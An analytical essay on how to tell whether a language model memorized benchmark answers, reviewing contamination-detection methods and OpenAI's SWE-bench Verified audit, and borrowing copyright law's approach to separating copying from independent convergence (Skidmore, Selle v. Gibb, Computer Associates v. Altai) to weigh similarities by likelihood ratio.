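Dong and colleagues proposed a different signal in 2024 with a method called CDD. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The evaluator has the model answer the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and counts how many tokens must change to turn one answer into another. A model that recites a memorized answer should produce almost the same text each time, which researchers call peaked output.

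Output is also peaked when a question has one natural answer. Asked for a Python function that checks whether a whole number is even, a competent model may write `return n % 2 == 0` every time. The distance between its answers would then be zero, and CDD would flag the problem as contaminated. CDD does not account for convergence, so it becomes less useful as models become more consistent.

Reinforcement learning adds to this difficulty because, as Tao and colleagues note, it narrows a model's output on clean problems as well as on those it has practised. They used it to train two models on some problems from each of four test sets, held out other problems of the same kind, and checked how well each method could tell the two groups apart. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, CDD and perplexity each averaged an AUC of 0.51 and Min-K% averaged 0.49, all close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

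In Tao and colleagues' own method, Self-Critique, the evaluator has the model solve a problem, then shows it the solution and asks for a different one. The evaluator compares how the entropy rises and falls over the two responses. If the pattern is much the same, the model has probably stayed on a route it learned in training. The method raised the average AUC to 0.70 on Qwen and 0.64 on the other model, although two of the four test sets had only 30 problems each. Self-Critique partly allows for convergence, because two different routes can lead to the same answer, but it can still misclassify a problem with only one sensible method as memorized.

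Reinforcement learning can also hide earlier contamination. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, models first learned from worked solutions to half the questions in each benchmark, and several tests could detect this. A short period of reinforcement learning on clean problems then made the contamination harder to detect, but the scores stayed inflated. The researchers attribute this to clipping, a standard limit on how strongly one training step can respond to a change in a response's probability. Without clipping, detection remained almost as good as before.

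They also contaminated fully trained reasoning models with worked solutions. Most contamination tests then did little better than chance, because the models had also become more confident on similar questions they had never seen. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated, just as a positive result is weak evidence of memorization when the text is predictable.

### Naming the file to edit

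To fix a bug, a programmer must first find the right file, usually by looking through the code. Liang and colleagues gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only the issue text and the project's name, and asked each to name a file that needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, and for 70 percent of those that did not mention a file path.

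To find out how much of this was general skill, Liang and colleagues repeated the test on other sets of issues. These are the averages for the ten models, calculated from the study's chart:

| Issues | Correct file |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.0% |
| Other tasks from SWE-bench | 63.5% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 50.0% |
| Other popular Python projects | 50.4% |

The ranges in the study's text differ somewhat from those in the last two rows, but they are also lower than the scores on SWE-bench Verified. Many bug reports evidently contain enough information for models to work out the right file. Models named the correct file only about 1.3 times as often on SWE-bench Verified as on the newer issues, so one correct file name is weak evidence that a model has memorized a task.

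The comparison with newer issues removes most of the effect of knowing the project. A model that knows how a project organizes its code has that advantage on both old and new issues, so that knowledge can't easily explain the 17-point gap. The chart does not support Liang and colleagues' further conclusion that models are biased toward the projects in SWE-bench, since the models did no better on new issues from those projects than on issues from other popular ones.

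The comparison does not control for difficulty. Engineers had screened the SWE-bench Verified tasks for clear descriptions, which make it easier to guess the right file. Newer issues may also concern files that a project added after a model's training ended. But most of the newer issues came after the original SWE-bench, not necessarily after the models' training, so the models may have memorized some of these too, and the gap would then understate memorization.

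In a second test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that each gold patch changes and had the models rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured the share of five-token sequences in the output that also appeared in the gold version. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 18.2 percent on newer issues from the same projects. The second figure roughly indicates how much overlap arises without recall of the fix, and Liang and colleagues accept that any correct solution will share some text with the reference. On SWE-bench Verified, the output resembled the gold version only slightly more than the buggy one, so much of the overlap was with code that the fix hadn't changed.

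Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, report much larger gaps. This study from the University of Waterloo tested two older Claude models on SWE-bench Verified and two comparison sets. BeetleBox supplied 500 issues from five other popular Python projects, and SWE-rebench supplied issues from 2025. With only the issue text, the models named every file in the fix almost six times as often on SWE-bench Verified as on BeetleBox, and about three times as often as on SWE-rebench. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the January 2025 issues from SWE-rebench:

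| Model receives | Model must name | SWE-bench Verified | BeetleBox | SWE-rebench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue only | Every file in the fix | 65.0% | 12.2% | 17.4% |
| Issue only | At least one file | 72.8% | 43.0% | 34.9% |
| Issue and list of files | Every file in the fix | 76.0% | 21.0% | 43.1% |
| Issue and list of files | At least one file | 83.6% | 68.6% | 87.2% |

The largest gaps appear only when a model must name every file. When one file was enough, Claude succeeded only 1.7 times as often on SWE-bench Verified as on BeetleBox, and 2.1 times as often as on SWE-rebench. One likely reason is that fixes in the comparison sets change more files, which makes a complete answer harder with or without memorization. Prathifkumar and colleagues do not report how many files the fixes change.

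When Claude also received a list of the project's files, it found at least one correct file slightly more often on SWE-rebench than on SWE-bench Verified. Much of its advantage on SWE-bench Verified when given only the issue may therefore have come from knowing which files the older projects contain. An experienced Django programmer would look for a faulty username validator in `validators.py`, although Prathifkumar and colleagues argue that nobody could logically solve the task with so little context. Neither study gave the test to programmers who knew the projects. The comparison sets control for a general ability to guess file names from bug reports, but they don't separate knowledge of a project from memory of a particular fix.

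### OpenAI's elicitation audit

OpenAI's February 2026 audit tested whether models could recall the fix itself. OpenAI had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. For one task, the model's written reasoning mentioned the Django release that had introduced a parameter the hidden tests required.

OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and it had 15 turns to draw information about the task out of the other model. It could change its approach after each reply and could write the opening words of the other model's response. After every turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared, from "none" to "strong". For each strong case, another judge checked that GPT-5 had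 not revealed too much. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the strong examples that the company published.

All three models reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. OpenAI concluded that each had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training, and that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. It recommended that developers report results on SWE-bench Pro instead.

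The audit partly guarded against mistaking derivation for recall. OpenAI chose models that do not reason at length before answering, and the second judge looked for leaked hints. But the questioner, GPT-5, knew the answer and had many attempts. If a model had a 5 percent chance of guessing a fix on each of 15 independent attempts, it would succeed at least once on 54 percent of tasks. GPT-5 could also base each question on the previous reply, so it might guide a model toward the fix without stating it.

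A better control would have been to run the same procedure on bugs fixed after the models' training ended. OpenAI's only comparison was with SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases and no complete word-for-word gold patch. Lower contamination would explain this difference, but SWE-bench Pro tasks also generally need larger fixes, which are harder both to guess and to recall.

A few distinctive details from each model are enough to support OpenAI's first conclusion, that every model had seen some of the material. The published examples vary in quality, and the old Astropy comment discussed earlier is among the weaker ones. The conclusion about scores requires much more evidence. OpenAI did not say how many of the cases were strong, and a model that can recall a fix under repeated questioning may still derive it in an ordinary test, where it can see the code.

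### How the methods treat convergence

| Method | Signal of memorization | Allowance for convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity and Min-K% Prob | The model gives the text a high probability | None; predictable text looks seen |
| Calibrated likelihood | The probability is higher than the text's difficulty explains | Partial; a suitable reference model is rarely available |
| Completion | The model continues a text word for word | Good with newer texts of the same kind as a control, otherwise little |
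| CDD | Repeated answers are nearly identical | None; one natural answer triggers it |
| Self-Critique | A second solution follows the same course as the first | Partial; a problem with only one sensible method can trigger it |
| Naming files from the issue | The model finds the right file without seeing the code | Partial; comparison sets differ in difficulty and familiarity |
| OpenAI's audit | The model reveals details of the task or fix under questioning | Limited; judges check for leaks, but there is no control set of new bugs |

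## How courts filter out similarities that prove nothing

Most tests for memorization make little allowance for convergence. American copyright courts must allow for it because independent creation is a complete defense to infringement. If two songwriters who have never heard each other's work write the same tune, neither has infringed. When a court finds two works alike, it must therefore decide whether the later author copied the earlier work or reached the same result independently.

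### Two questions in a copyright case

A copyright owner who sues must prove that the defendant copied the work and that the copying was unlawful. *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (McKeown, 2020), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the western United States (the Ninth Circuit), treats these as separate questions. The first is whether the defendant took anything from the plaintiff's work, and the second is whether what the defendant took was protected. Copyright protects an author's original expression but not ideas or common building blocks, so a defendant who admits to copying can still win. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model recalled an answer faces only the first question.

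Defendants seldom confess to copying and witnesses are rare, so plaintiffs usually rely on circumstantial evidence. They try to show access, an opportunity to have seen or heard the earlier work, and probative similarity, a resemblance that points to copying rather than to coincidence, independent creation or a source that both authors used. Unintentional copying also counts. Common sources matter for AI models too. When problems in wireless mathematics matched older papers word for word, the reason was often a standard definition that everyone in the field uses.

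*Skidmore* concerned the opening of Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven," released in 1971. A trustee for the late guitarist Randy Wolfe claimed the opening came from "Taurus," an instrumental Wolfe had written a few years earlier for his band, Spirit. The two bands had performed at the same venue at least three times, Led Zeppelin had played another of Spirit's songs, and the guitarist Jimmy Page owned the album that contains "Taurus." Page denied knowing the piece, but the jury found that he and the singer Robert Plant had had access to it.

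The trustee's expert listed five similarities. Both pieces use a descending chromatic scale, which on a piano means playing neighboring keys from right to left, and both skip the same note. The notes of the scale last equally long in each piece. The pieces also share a steady rhythm, three pairs of notes, and the proportions in which certain notes occur. Led Zeppelin's expert replied that nobody can own a chromatic scale and that the remaining similarities were common or random. He compared the shared pairs of notes to the letters "ab" in "crab" and "absent," and the shared proportions to "senator" and "treason" having the same letters.

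The jury decided that the original elements of "Taurus" were not similar to "Stairway to Heaven," and Led Zeppelin won. The law professors Balganesh and Menell (2022) point out in *Proving Copying* that the verdict form had a question about access but none about whether the band had actually copied.

A plaintiff with no evidence of access can still prove copying if the similarity is striking, meaning so close that independent creation is not a reasonable explanation. *Selle v. Gibb* shows how hard this can be. Ronald Selle accused the Bee Gees of copying one of his songs in "How Deep Is Your Love." No one had published Selle's song or played it on the radio, though he had performed it a few times near Chicago and sent it to eleven music companies. His expert testified that nobody could have written the two songs independently, and that he knew of no other pair of songs by different composers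 with so many striking similarities. The Bee Gees called no expert, and the jury found against them. The trial judge set the verdict aside, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 1984.

An expert's testimony that they know of no comparable pair is stronger evidence the more pairs they have compared. To infer copying from similarity alone, a jury needs some idea of how often unrelated songs match that closely, and Selle's expert gave no such rate. The appeals court also could not rule out a common source. Balganesh and Menell note that later courts have read *Selle* as requiring separate evidence of access when there is reason to suspect such a source. Judge Richard Posner observed in a 1997 case about stuffed toys that two works may be identical because both copy something in the public domain.

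When the evidence rules out a common source, a court can infer access from the similarity itself, then infer copying from the access and similarity together. An evaluator reasons the same way when a model reproduces a canary string.

### Computer Associates v. Altai

Courts' best-known method for comparing the structure of computer programs comes from a dispute between two companies that sold scheduling software for IBM mainframes. The mainframes ran three operating systems, and software written for one would not run on another without changes. Computer Associates, one of the two companies, put everything in its scheduler that depended on the operating system into a single component, ADAPTER, which translated the scheduler's requests into the form each system required. The company could therefore write the rest of the scheduler once.

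Altai sold a rival scheduler, ZEKE, for one of the three systems and wanted a version for a second. James Williams of Altai recruited an old friend, Claude Arney, who had worked on ADAPTER, to write it. Arney left Computer Associates in January 1984 with copies of ADAPTER's source code, in breach of his employment agreements. He persuaded Williams that ZEKE should have a component like ADAPTER, without mentioning where he got the idea, and wrote that component, OSCAR, in four months. About 30 percent of OSCAR came from ADAPTER. Nobody else at Altai knew this until Computer Associates sued in August 1988.

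The trial court awarded Computer Associates $364,444 for the copied version, and Altai did not appeal the award. By then it had replaced the program. The trial ruling, *Computer Associates International Inc. v. Altai Inc* (Pratt, 1991), describes Altai's precautions. Altai locked away the ADAPTER code and excluded Arney from the work. Its eight other programmers, none of whom had helped develop OSCAR, wrote the new version without seeing the old one and were forbidden to talk to Arney. Williams gave them a brief description of each service that ZEKE needed from the operating system, which he based mainly on ZEKE itself. They finished by mid-November 1988, after about six work-months.

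These programmers came close to being control solvers. In an earlier case, *NEC v. Intel*, Intel accused NEC of copying, and NEC used an isolated programmer to show how much independent work would resemble the original. But Altai's precautions left a gap, because Williams had gone through OSCAR with Arney to find out which sections Arney had copied. Computer Associates argued that details of ADAPTER had reached the new version through those conversations.

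Pratt did not decide whether Altai had access to ADAPTER while rewriting OSCAR. He assumed that it did and considered only whether the new program was substantially similar. An evaluator can likewise assume that a model has seen a public benchmark's answers and examine what its output adds to them.

The new OSCAR shared almost no lines with ADAPTER. Computer Associates argued that the structure was still the same, and this became the main copyright issue on appeal.

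### Abstraction, filtration and comparison

An earlier ruling in another court, *Whelan v. Jaslow*, had offered a simple way to separate a program's ideas from their expression. The program's overall purpose was its idea, and everything not necessary to that purpose was expression. For a program that managed a dental laboratory, the idea was to run the lab efficiently. Since programmers could do that in many ways, copyright protected almost every choice they made.

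In the appeal ruling, *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.*, Walker (1992) rejects this approach. A program consists of many smaller programs, each with its own purpose. A programmer writing software to manage a dental laboratory has many designs to choose from, but one who has already decided to sort invoices by date has only a few. Whether a choice was free therefore depends on which level of the program is being examined. Walker recommends a three-step procedure.

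In the first step, abstraction, the court retraces the designer's work from the original program's code back to its overall function and describes the structure at each level. In this case the levels were, in order, the code, the parameter lists (the information that parts of the program pass to one another), the services requested from the operating system, and a general outline.

In the second step, filtration, the court examines the elements at each level and removes those that copyright does not protect. In the third step, comparison, the court decides whether the defendant copied any of what remains. It also considers how important the copied part is to the original program, so copying a small part can matter if the program needs that part to work.

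Pratt had filtered the suspect program, OSCAR, but Walker prefers to filter the original. The suspect program may contain its own material that is irrelevant to the dispute, and analyzing that material wastes time. Starting with the suspect program may also lead a court to overlook a copied part that is small but vital to the original. An evaluator who followed this advice would filter the gold patch before looking at the model's patch.

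### What the filters remove

Merger applies when there is essentially only one way to express an idea, because protecting the expression would then give its author a monopoly on the idea. The principle goes back to *Baker v. Selden*, an 1879 Supreme Court case about a book that explained a bookkeeping system. The book included ruled forms with headings, and nobody could use the system without forms much like them. The Court held that copyright in the book did not cover the forms.

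Walker extends the merger doctrine to choices dictated by efficiency. A programmer may in theory have many ways to write a routine, but only one or two may be efficient enough to use. The court should ask whether a particular set of modules is necessary to implement part of the program efficiently. If it is, copyright does not protect the choice of modules.

Another filter removes stock elements, which lawyers call *scènes à faire*. An earlier case in the same court concerned several works about the Hindenburg, the German airship that burned in 1937. They shared scenes in German beer halls, Nazi greetings and certain German songs. The court gave these similarities no weight, because such details are standard in any treatment of the period. Software has its own equivalents, which arise from constraints outside the program. Walker lists five:

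1. the mechanical specifications of the computer on which the program will run;
2. compatibility with other programs that it must work with;
3. the computer manufacturer's design standards;
4. the demands of the industry that the program serves;
5. widely accepted programming practices.

Courts had already recognized several of these. In one case, programs for cotton traders resembled each other because the cotton market required the similarities. In another, the hardware limited how users could move around the screen. A third court refused to protect four modules of a teleprompter program because any such program would contain them.

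The five factors constrain programmers to different degrees. Compatibility often leaves no choice, since a program that sends the operating system a request in the wrong form will fail. A programmer can depart from an accepted practice and still produce working code. Copyright law can treat the two alike because it protects neither. For an evaluator, a match on a forced element, one that the task, efficiency or compatibility dictates, has a likelihood ratio of about 1, since every correct solver will include it. A match on a stock element can have a slightly higher ratio. If 80 percent of independent programmers follow a practice, a match on it has a ratio of 1/0.8, or 1.25.

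The last filter removes material in the public domain, including code that programmers exchange freely. Two programs may share such material because both programmers took it from the same source.

The trial court had appointed its own expert, Randall Davis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He weighted each type of similarity by its importance in the overall comparison. The table lists these weights beside the trial court's findings about the rewritten OSCAR. The appeals court accepted those findings. A macro is a single instruction that starts a series of operations.

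| Part of the program | Weight | Similarity to ADAPTER |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1,000 | Virtually no identical lines |
| Parameter lists | 100 | At most a few similar to protected elements; the rest in the public domain or dictated by function |
| Macros | 100 | The same as for parameter lists |
| List of services | 1 | Considerable overlap, largely dictated by the operating system and the programs that OSCAR served |
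| Organization chart | None | Too simple and obvious to matter |

Davis set his weights by expert judgment of importance rather than by measuring how often independent programs match. Still, it makes sense that he gives less weight to similarities described more generally, because two programs that do the same job will look alike if described generally enough.

### Why efficient structure is weak evidence of copying

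Merger mainly protects the public's freedom to use ideas, but Walker also gives a reason based on proof. Every software company wants efficient programs, and a given task may have only a few efficient solutions, so programmers working independently may arrive at the same one. A shared efficient structure may therefore suggest independent creation as readily as copying. Walker concludes that such evidence is "not particularly probative of copying" and that courts should disregard it.

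A match on the only efficient structure has a likelihood ratio of 1. If there are two efficient structures and programmers are equally likely to choose either, the ratio is 2. A court that disregards the match treats the ratio as 1 in both cases.

Ignoring one match with a ratio of 2 does little harm, but ignoring many such matches could do a lot. Suppose a programmer faces ten separate choices, each between two equally good options. If two programs agree on all ten, the combined ratio is 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, but a court that filtered the choices one at a time might discard them all.

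The calculation works only if the choices are independent, and often they are not. Skidmore's expert argued that the five similarities mattered in combination, but two of them partly overlap, because pieces built on the same descending scale tend to use similar notes in similar proportions. Multiplying five separate ratios would therefore count the scale more than once.

### The two jobs that filtration does

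Walker describes the purpose of filtration, strictly speaking, as defining the scope of the plaintiff's copyright. Filtration also discards weak evidence that the defendant copied, and only this function is useful to an evaluator. A model's developer doesn't need permission to use an efficient algorithm, and whether anyone owns it has no bearing on whether the model remembered it.

The rewritten OSCAR illustrates the difference. Altai got the idea of putting every operating system call in one component from Arney, who knew it from ADAPTER, and the rewrite kept that design. Copyright did not prevent this, because the design was an idea. Other companies had also used it before Computer Associates did. The court filtered the design out of the comparison even though Altai had got it from ADAPTER.

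The appeals court recognized something similar about trade secrets, which can include ideas that copyright doesn't protect. It first upheld the dismissal of Computer Associates' trade secret claims. On rehearing, it sent them back to the trial court because the new OSCAR, even if it contained no protected expression, might still contain secrets from ADAPTER that Arney had brought with him.

Similarly, when a model's answer to an AIME problem matches the answer key, the match adds no evidence of copying, but the model may still have seen the integer in training and recalled it. Filtering out the match therefore doesn't show that the model derived the answer.

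Courts can tolerate this uncertainty because the plaintiff has the burden of proof. There was some evidence that Altai had copied parameter lists and macros, but Davis could not determine whether it had done so to any significant extent, so Computer Associates lost on that point. An evaluator has no equivalent rule for deciding unclear cases. If there was a 20 percent chance that a model had memorized an answer, and the match has a likelihood ratio of 1, the chance is still 20 percent, and reporting the answer as derived would be a mistake.

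An evaluator who adopted every legal filter would also lose good evidence. As McKeown explains, a court deciding whether the defendant copied may consider similarities in unprotected elements as well as protected ones. Copyright does not protect facts, for example, but if two reference books share the same false fact, one of them may well have copied. Copyright doesn't protect the name of a single function either. But if a model given only the issue text calls its function `get_annotation`, as the hidden tests in the Pylint task require, the name is strong evidence of exposure because so many other names would have suited the function.

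Some similarities fail both the legal and the evidential filter. McKeown cites a fellow judge's calculation that the twelve notes of the chromatic scale allow only 12<sup>3</sup>, or 1,728, sequences of three notes, few of which would be useful in a song. Copyright does not protect a phrase that short. Because there are so few to choose from, songwriters will also repeat one another's three-note phrases by accident, so a match is weak evidence of copying.

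### The inverse ratio rule

Courts disagree about how to combine evidence of access with evidence of similarity. Under the inverse ratio rule, the stronger the evidence of access, the less similarity a plaintiff needs to prove copying, and vice versa. In *Skidmore*, the Ninth Circuit abandoned the rule after using it on and off for more than 40 years. Balganesh and Menell think this was a mistake.

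Their defense is based on how circumstantial evidence works. They give the example of a defendant who belonged to a library that owned the plaintiff's book. Membership alone proves almost nothing, but it could support a finding of copying if the two books were very similar. If library records showed that the defendant had borrowed the book, less similarity would be enough. Evidence of access and evidence of similarity each make the other more informative, so a court should judge them together.

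The odds formula leads to the same rule:

odds of copying = odds given the evidence of access × likelihood ratio of the similarity

In a civil case the plaintiff must show that copying is more likely than not, so the final odds must be greater than 1. Suppose, using invented numbers, the starting odds of copying are 1 to 200 for someone who was only a library member and 1 to 5 for someone who borrowed the book. The similarity then needs a likelihood ratio above 200 in the first case but only above 5 in the second. Better evidence of access lowers the required ratio whenever it raises the starting odds.

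McKeown doubts that more access makes copying more likely, and she quotes a commentator who argues that it does not. She warns that the rule, taken to its limit, would let a plaintiff with complete proof of access win without showing any similarity. She also objects that the rule favors the owners of popular works, since almost everyone has access to them, and that it tells jurors how to reach their decision. In her view, access shows that copying was possible, and the plaintiff must then prove similarity to the same standard in every case.

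The warning about complete access is mathematically mistaken. Copying normally leaves some resemblance, so a complete lack of similarity has a likelihood ratio far below 1. If the odds given access were even and the ratio were 0.01, the final odds would be 100 to 1 against copying. Balganesh and Menell reach the same conclusion from the legal requirement that the defendant must have produced a copy. They add that courts applying the rule had always demanded some similarity.

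They are less consistent about whether access makes copying more likely. In the main argument, they say that someone who has heard a song fifty times is more likely to have copied it than someone who has heard it once. In a footnote, they write that access does not make copying more likely but is a necessary condition for it. Yet evidence that a necessary condition was met does raise the probability of copying, because it rules out the cases in which copying was impossible. Their formula for the likelihood ratio is correct, but their wording describes the probability of copying given the evidence, the same confusion that the forensic scientists warn against in their doping example.

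A more serious problem is that Balganesh and Menell measure similarity by its amount. They treat an 85 percent overlap between two literary works as better evidence than a 10 percent overlap, and identical works as the best evidence, with an exception for works that share a source. This measure can be badly wrong for constrained work, though it may be reasonable for novels, where writers have great freedom. Two correct answers to the same AIME problem are identical whether or not one was copied, so the match is no evidence of copying. But a few arbitrary words shared by two long programs could be strong evidence. The formula should therefore use the likelihood ratio of the similarity, for which the percentage of matching text is a poor substitute.

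The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Much of the Ninth Circuit's confusion began with a 1977 ruling that let strong evidence of access lower the standard for substantial similarity, the term courts use when deciding whether copying was unlawful. That makes no sense, because how often a defendant heard a song has no bearing on whether its opening notes are protected. Balganesh and Menell agree, and they credit a 2018 decision with confining the rule to the question of whether the defendant copied. They would have kept the rule in that limited form. McKeown abolishes it but still allows access to serve as circumstantial evidence of copying, so a jury can still weigh access and similarity together without an instruction to do so.

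McKeown also counts four federal appeals courts that had rejected the rule, including the one that decided *Altai*. Balganesh and Menell reply that the *Altai* court continued to apply the rule, at least in substance, in 2003 and afterward.

For evaluators, the defenders have the better argument. Evidence of exposure should affect how much similarity it takes to conclude that a model recalled an answer. The objection about popular works has some merit as a point about fairness between copyright owners, but a model is more likely to have seen a famous problem than an obscure one. Fame can also make a match less informative, because once many people have discussed a solution or borrowed from it, a model can learn its distinctive features without seeing the original.

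McKeown also observes that access means less now that so much is available online, since a plaintiff may establish it by showing that a work can be streamed. Exposure to old public benchmarks also means less, because most new models were probably exposed to their problems in training. This raises the starting odds of recall for nearly every answer, so it gives an evaluator little help in telling which answers the model recalled. The evaluator has to rely on the similarities, whose weight depends on how often independent solvers would have produced them.

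## The view that only similarity the task did not require counts

Two patches that fix the same bug always have something in common. On this view, an evaluator should first set aside whatever the task would have led any good solver to write, and count only the remaining similarity between the model's patch and the gold patch as evidence of memorization. If there was only one sensible fix, an exact match does not count against the model, even if the model had seen the fix before.

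An evaluator borrows the copyright filters only to discard weak evidence, so the only good reason to remove an element is that independent solvers would often produce it.

### Turning the legal steps into a procedure

Walker's three steps carry over to a coding task as follows:

1. Split the gold patch into levels, from the general to the particular. For a bug fix, these might be the behavior that changes, the method, the place in the code, the names and the exact wording.
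2. At each level, remove the forced elements and give very little weight to the stock elements.
3. Check whether the model's patch contains any of what remains, and estimate how often a control solver would have written the same thing.

An evaluator who follows Walker's advice to filter the original, not the suspected copy, can list the free choices in the gold patch before opening the model's patch. This also keeps them from picking out a coincidence afterwards and calling it distinctive. The same list works for every model that attempts the task.

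The legal filters need one change, because a constraint can explain a match only if the solver could have known about it. SWE-bench gives the model the issue text and the old code, so an evaluator should remove anything that either supplies. But the evaluator should keep a name that only the hidden tests require, even if a court would discard it as necessary for compatibility, because a solver who hasn't seen the tests can't know that the name is required.

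OpenAI's explanation of why it dropped SWE-bench Verified describes five tasks in enough detail to try the procedure, and the original discussion of each bug is public. Three come from OpenAI's memory tests, in which GPT-5 questioned other models. The other two have hidden tests that require a name the task description doesn't state. SWE-bench labels each task with its project and pull request number, so django-11451 is pull request 11451 in Django.

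### Fixes that the issue text gives away

That task concerns `authenticate()`, the Django function that checks a username and password at login. The function searched the database for the user even when the username was missing. In the text of the issue, *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, Augustin proposes ending the function early with two lines, `if username is None or password is None:` and `return`. The gold patch consists of exactly those two lines.

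Augustin also showed where the new lines belong. Some websites identify users by another field, such as an email address, and the name may then arrive under that field, so the function starts with a fallback that fetches it from there. Augustin put the new lines after this fallback, and so does the gold patch. A model taking the ordinary test can read both the whole fix and its position in the issue text, so matching the gold patch on either leaves no residue.

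In the memory test, GPT-5.2 was given only the task's ID and part of the title, about not querying the database when the username is missing. Its answer, which was labeled a best guess, did not match the gold patch exactly, although OpenAI reports that it did. The condition was right, but it came before the fallback, so the function would reject any login that supplies the name under the other field. GPT-5.2's version of the function also begins with a line that was not in the code being patched.

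Most of what GPT-5.2 got right follows from the hint. A programmer who knows Django would expect a database query about usernames to be in the function that checks logins, and the hint includes half of the condition. The other half, about the password, is a natural addition, but it isn't in the hint, so it counts as a small similarity that the task did not require.

The misplaced lines are evidence against memorization. Suppose a model reciting the patch would misplace them one time in ten, and a model reconstructing it from the hint would do so half the time. The misplacement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, which cancels a matching detail with a ratio of 5. These rates are guesses, but an evaluator who counts only the matches will overstate the case for memorization.

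The username check in django-11099 is similar. In an ordinary test, Grosse's issue text and the old code leave only the choice between `^` and `\A` at the start of the pattern.

According to OpenAI, Gemini 3 Flash had only the task's ID in the memory test, yet it named the two validators, printed the corrected pattern with `^`, and gave the right line numbers for the change. It couldn't have taken these details from the issue text, so they are evidence of memorization, including those that prove nothing in the ordinary test, where the model can read the issue.

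These details are evidence of different things. Django's released source code contains the corrected pattern, so a model could know it without having seen the benchmark or the pull request. The line numbers follow from the pattern's position in the file. The best evidence in the example is the connection between the number 11099 and this bug, because Django's source code does not make that connection and someone guessing would have had thousands of pull requests to choose from. It suggests that Gemini's training data included the pull request, the benchmark or some page that quotes one of them.

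Gemini's copy of the issue text is less impressive. The opening matches, but Grosse recommended a pattern that starts with `\A`, while the pattern in Gemini's copy starts with `^`, as in the gold patch. The model may have remembered the fix and used it to fill in the description.

Claude Opus 4.5's memory test used astropy-13236. Astropy converted a certain kind of array to a special type when a user added it to a table, and the developers wanted to stop this. The gold patch deletes the seven lines responsible: a two-line comment, four lines of code and a blank line.

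OpenAI credits Opus with recalling the change that the pull request introduced, but everything Opus quoted was in Astropy before the fix. GPT-5 had asked only for the location of the old code, the comment above it and the lines that the fix changed. The quoted code could also have come from the issue text, since Lightrun's copy of the original issue, *Consider removing auto-transform of structured column into NdarrayMixin*, includes the same lines and comment. Opus wrote only one thing about the fix itself, that the pull request "removed/changed" the code to stop the conversion, and the question had already said that the issue was about stopping it.

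The quote therefore shows that Opus knew Astropy's old code, but not that it knew the fix. The ordinary test would provide even less to compare, because a deletion adds no new wording. The model does still have one choice to make, because the issue proposes warning users in one version and deleting the code in the next, while the gold patch only deletes it. A model that skips the warning is slightly more likely to know the fix, although it may have decided that the time for a warning had passed.

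### Names that the hidden tests require

The remaining two tasks can't be solved from the issue text alone, because the hidden tests use names the text doesn't give. A defender of the model can reply that a good programmer guesses such names from the project's style. Readers can check that reply against the public record of django-14725.

The task concerns model formsets, which let a web page edit several database records at once. A user could tamper with the page to also create new records. In *Provide a way for model formsets to disallow new object creation*, Graham asked for a way to prevent this. The hidden tests use a setting called `edit_only`, a name the issue does not explicitly require. OpenAI cites the task as one of the supposedly near-impossible ones that GPT-5.2 solved.

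The name is easier to guess than this suggests. Graham complained that formsets had no way to create an "edit only" view, and a Python programmer who turned that phrase into a name would write `edit_only`.

At least two programmers started work from Graham's description before anyone had merged a fix. Rav (2016), in a mailing-list message with the same title as the issue, proposed a setting called `can_create`. Three years later Parth Patil took over and chose `edit_only` (*GSoC Task 6*, 2019). The programmer who finally got a fix merged based it on Patil's, so the name in the merged fix wasn't chosen independently. If half of all solvers would choose `edit_only`, the name has a likelihood ratio of 2.

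Two people are far too few to establish the rate. An evaluator who began with no opinion about it and learned that one of the two programmers had chosen the name could conclude only that the true rate is probably between 9 and 91 percent, so the ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 11.

A solver who followed the project's naming style would have missed the required name and failed the hidden tests, though one who copied the wording of the issue could have passed. Django already had settings that begin with `can_`, and after the fix was in place, another developer, Matthias Kestenholz, suggested on Graham's issue page that `can_add` would be more consistent. Rav's `can_create` follows that pattern too.

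Rav and Patil also differed on the method. Rav proposed limiting the number of forms a user could submit, while Patil's code left the forms alone and skipped the step that saves new records. The method was less of a free choice than this difference suggests. Rav acknowledged that the limit did not seem sufficient for model formsets, and Patil's page shows that the saving function had one step for existing records and another for new ones, so leaving out the second is close to forced. A match on the method therefore adds little evidence beyond the match on the name.

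The best evidence in this case is in GPT-5.2's written reasoning. OpenAI quotes the model describing an `edit_only` parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", both later versions of Django than the one it was editing. A model inventing the name would have no reason to mention when Django added it. GPT-5.2 had evidently memorized the parameter from Django's later code or documentation. An evaluator who compared only the patches would have missed this evidence and given the name a ratio of about 2.

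A solver can know the setting's name without having memorized the patch. A programmer who uses a recent version of Django may know the name and still have to work out how to add the setting. But the name is the part of this task that a solver can't derive with confidence, so recalling it removes the main obstacle.

Guessing is much harder in pylint-4551, which OpenAI presents as an example of an unfair test, not of memorization. Pylint includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. The request, *Use Python type hints for UML generation*, is for the diagrams to include type hints, notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. It includes one example of the desired output and no function names.

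The programmer who wrote the fix moved some of the code into reusable functions in a file called `utils.py`. The hidden tests import two of these, `get_annotation` and `infer_node`, along with an existing function, `get_visibility`. The name `get_annotation` is much easier to guess than `infer_node`, because `get_visibility` sets a pattern and programmers often call type hints annotations. Nothing in the request requires a separate function for what `infer_node` does.

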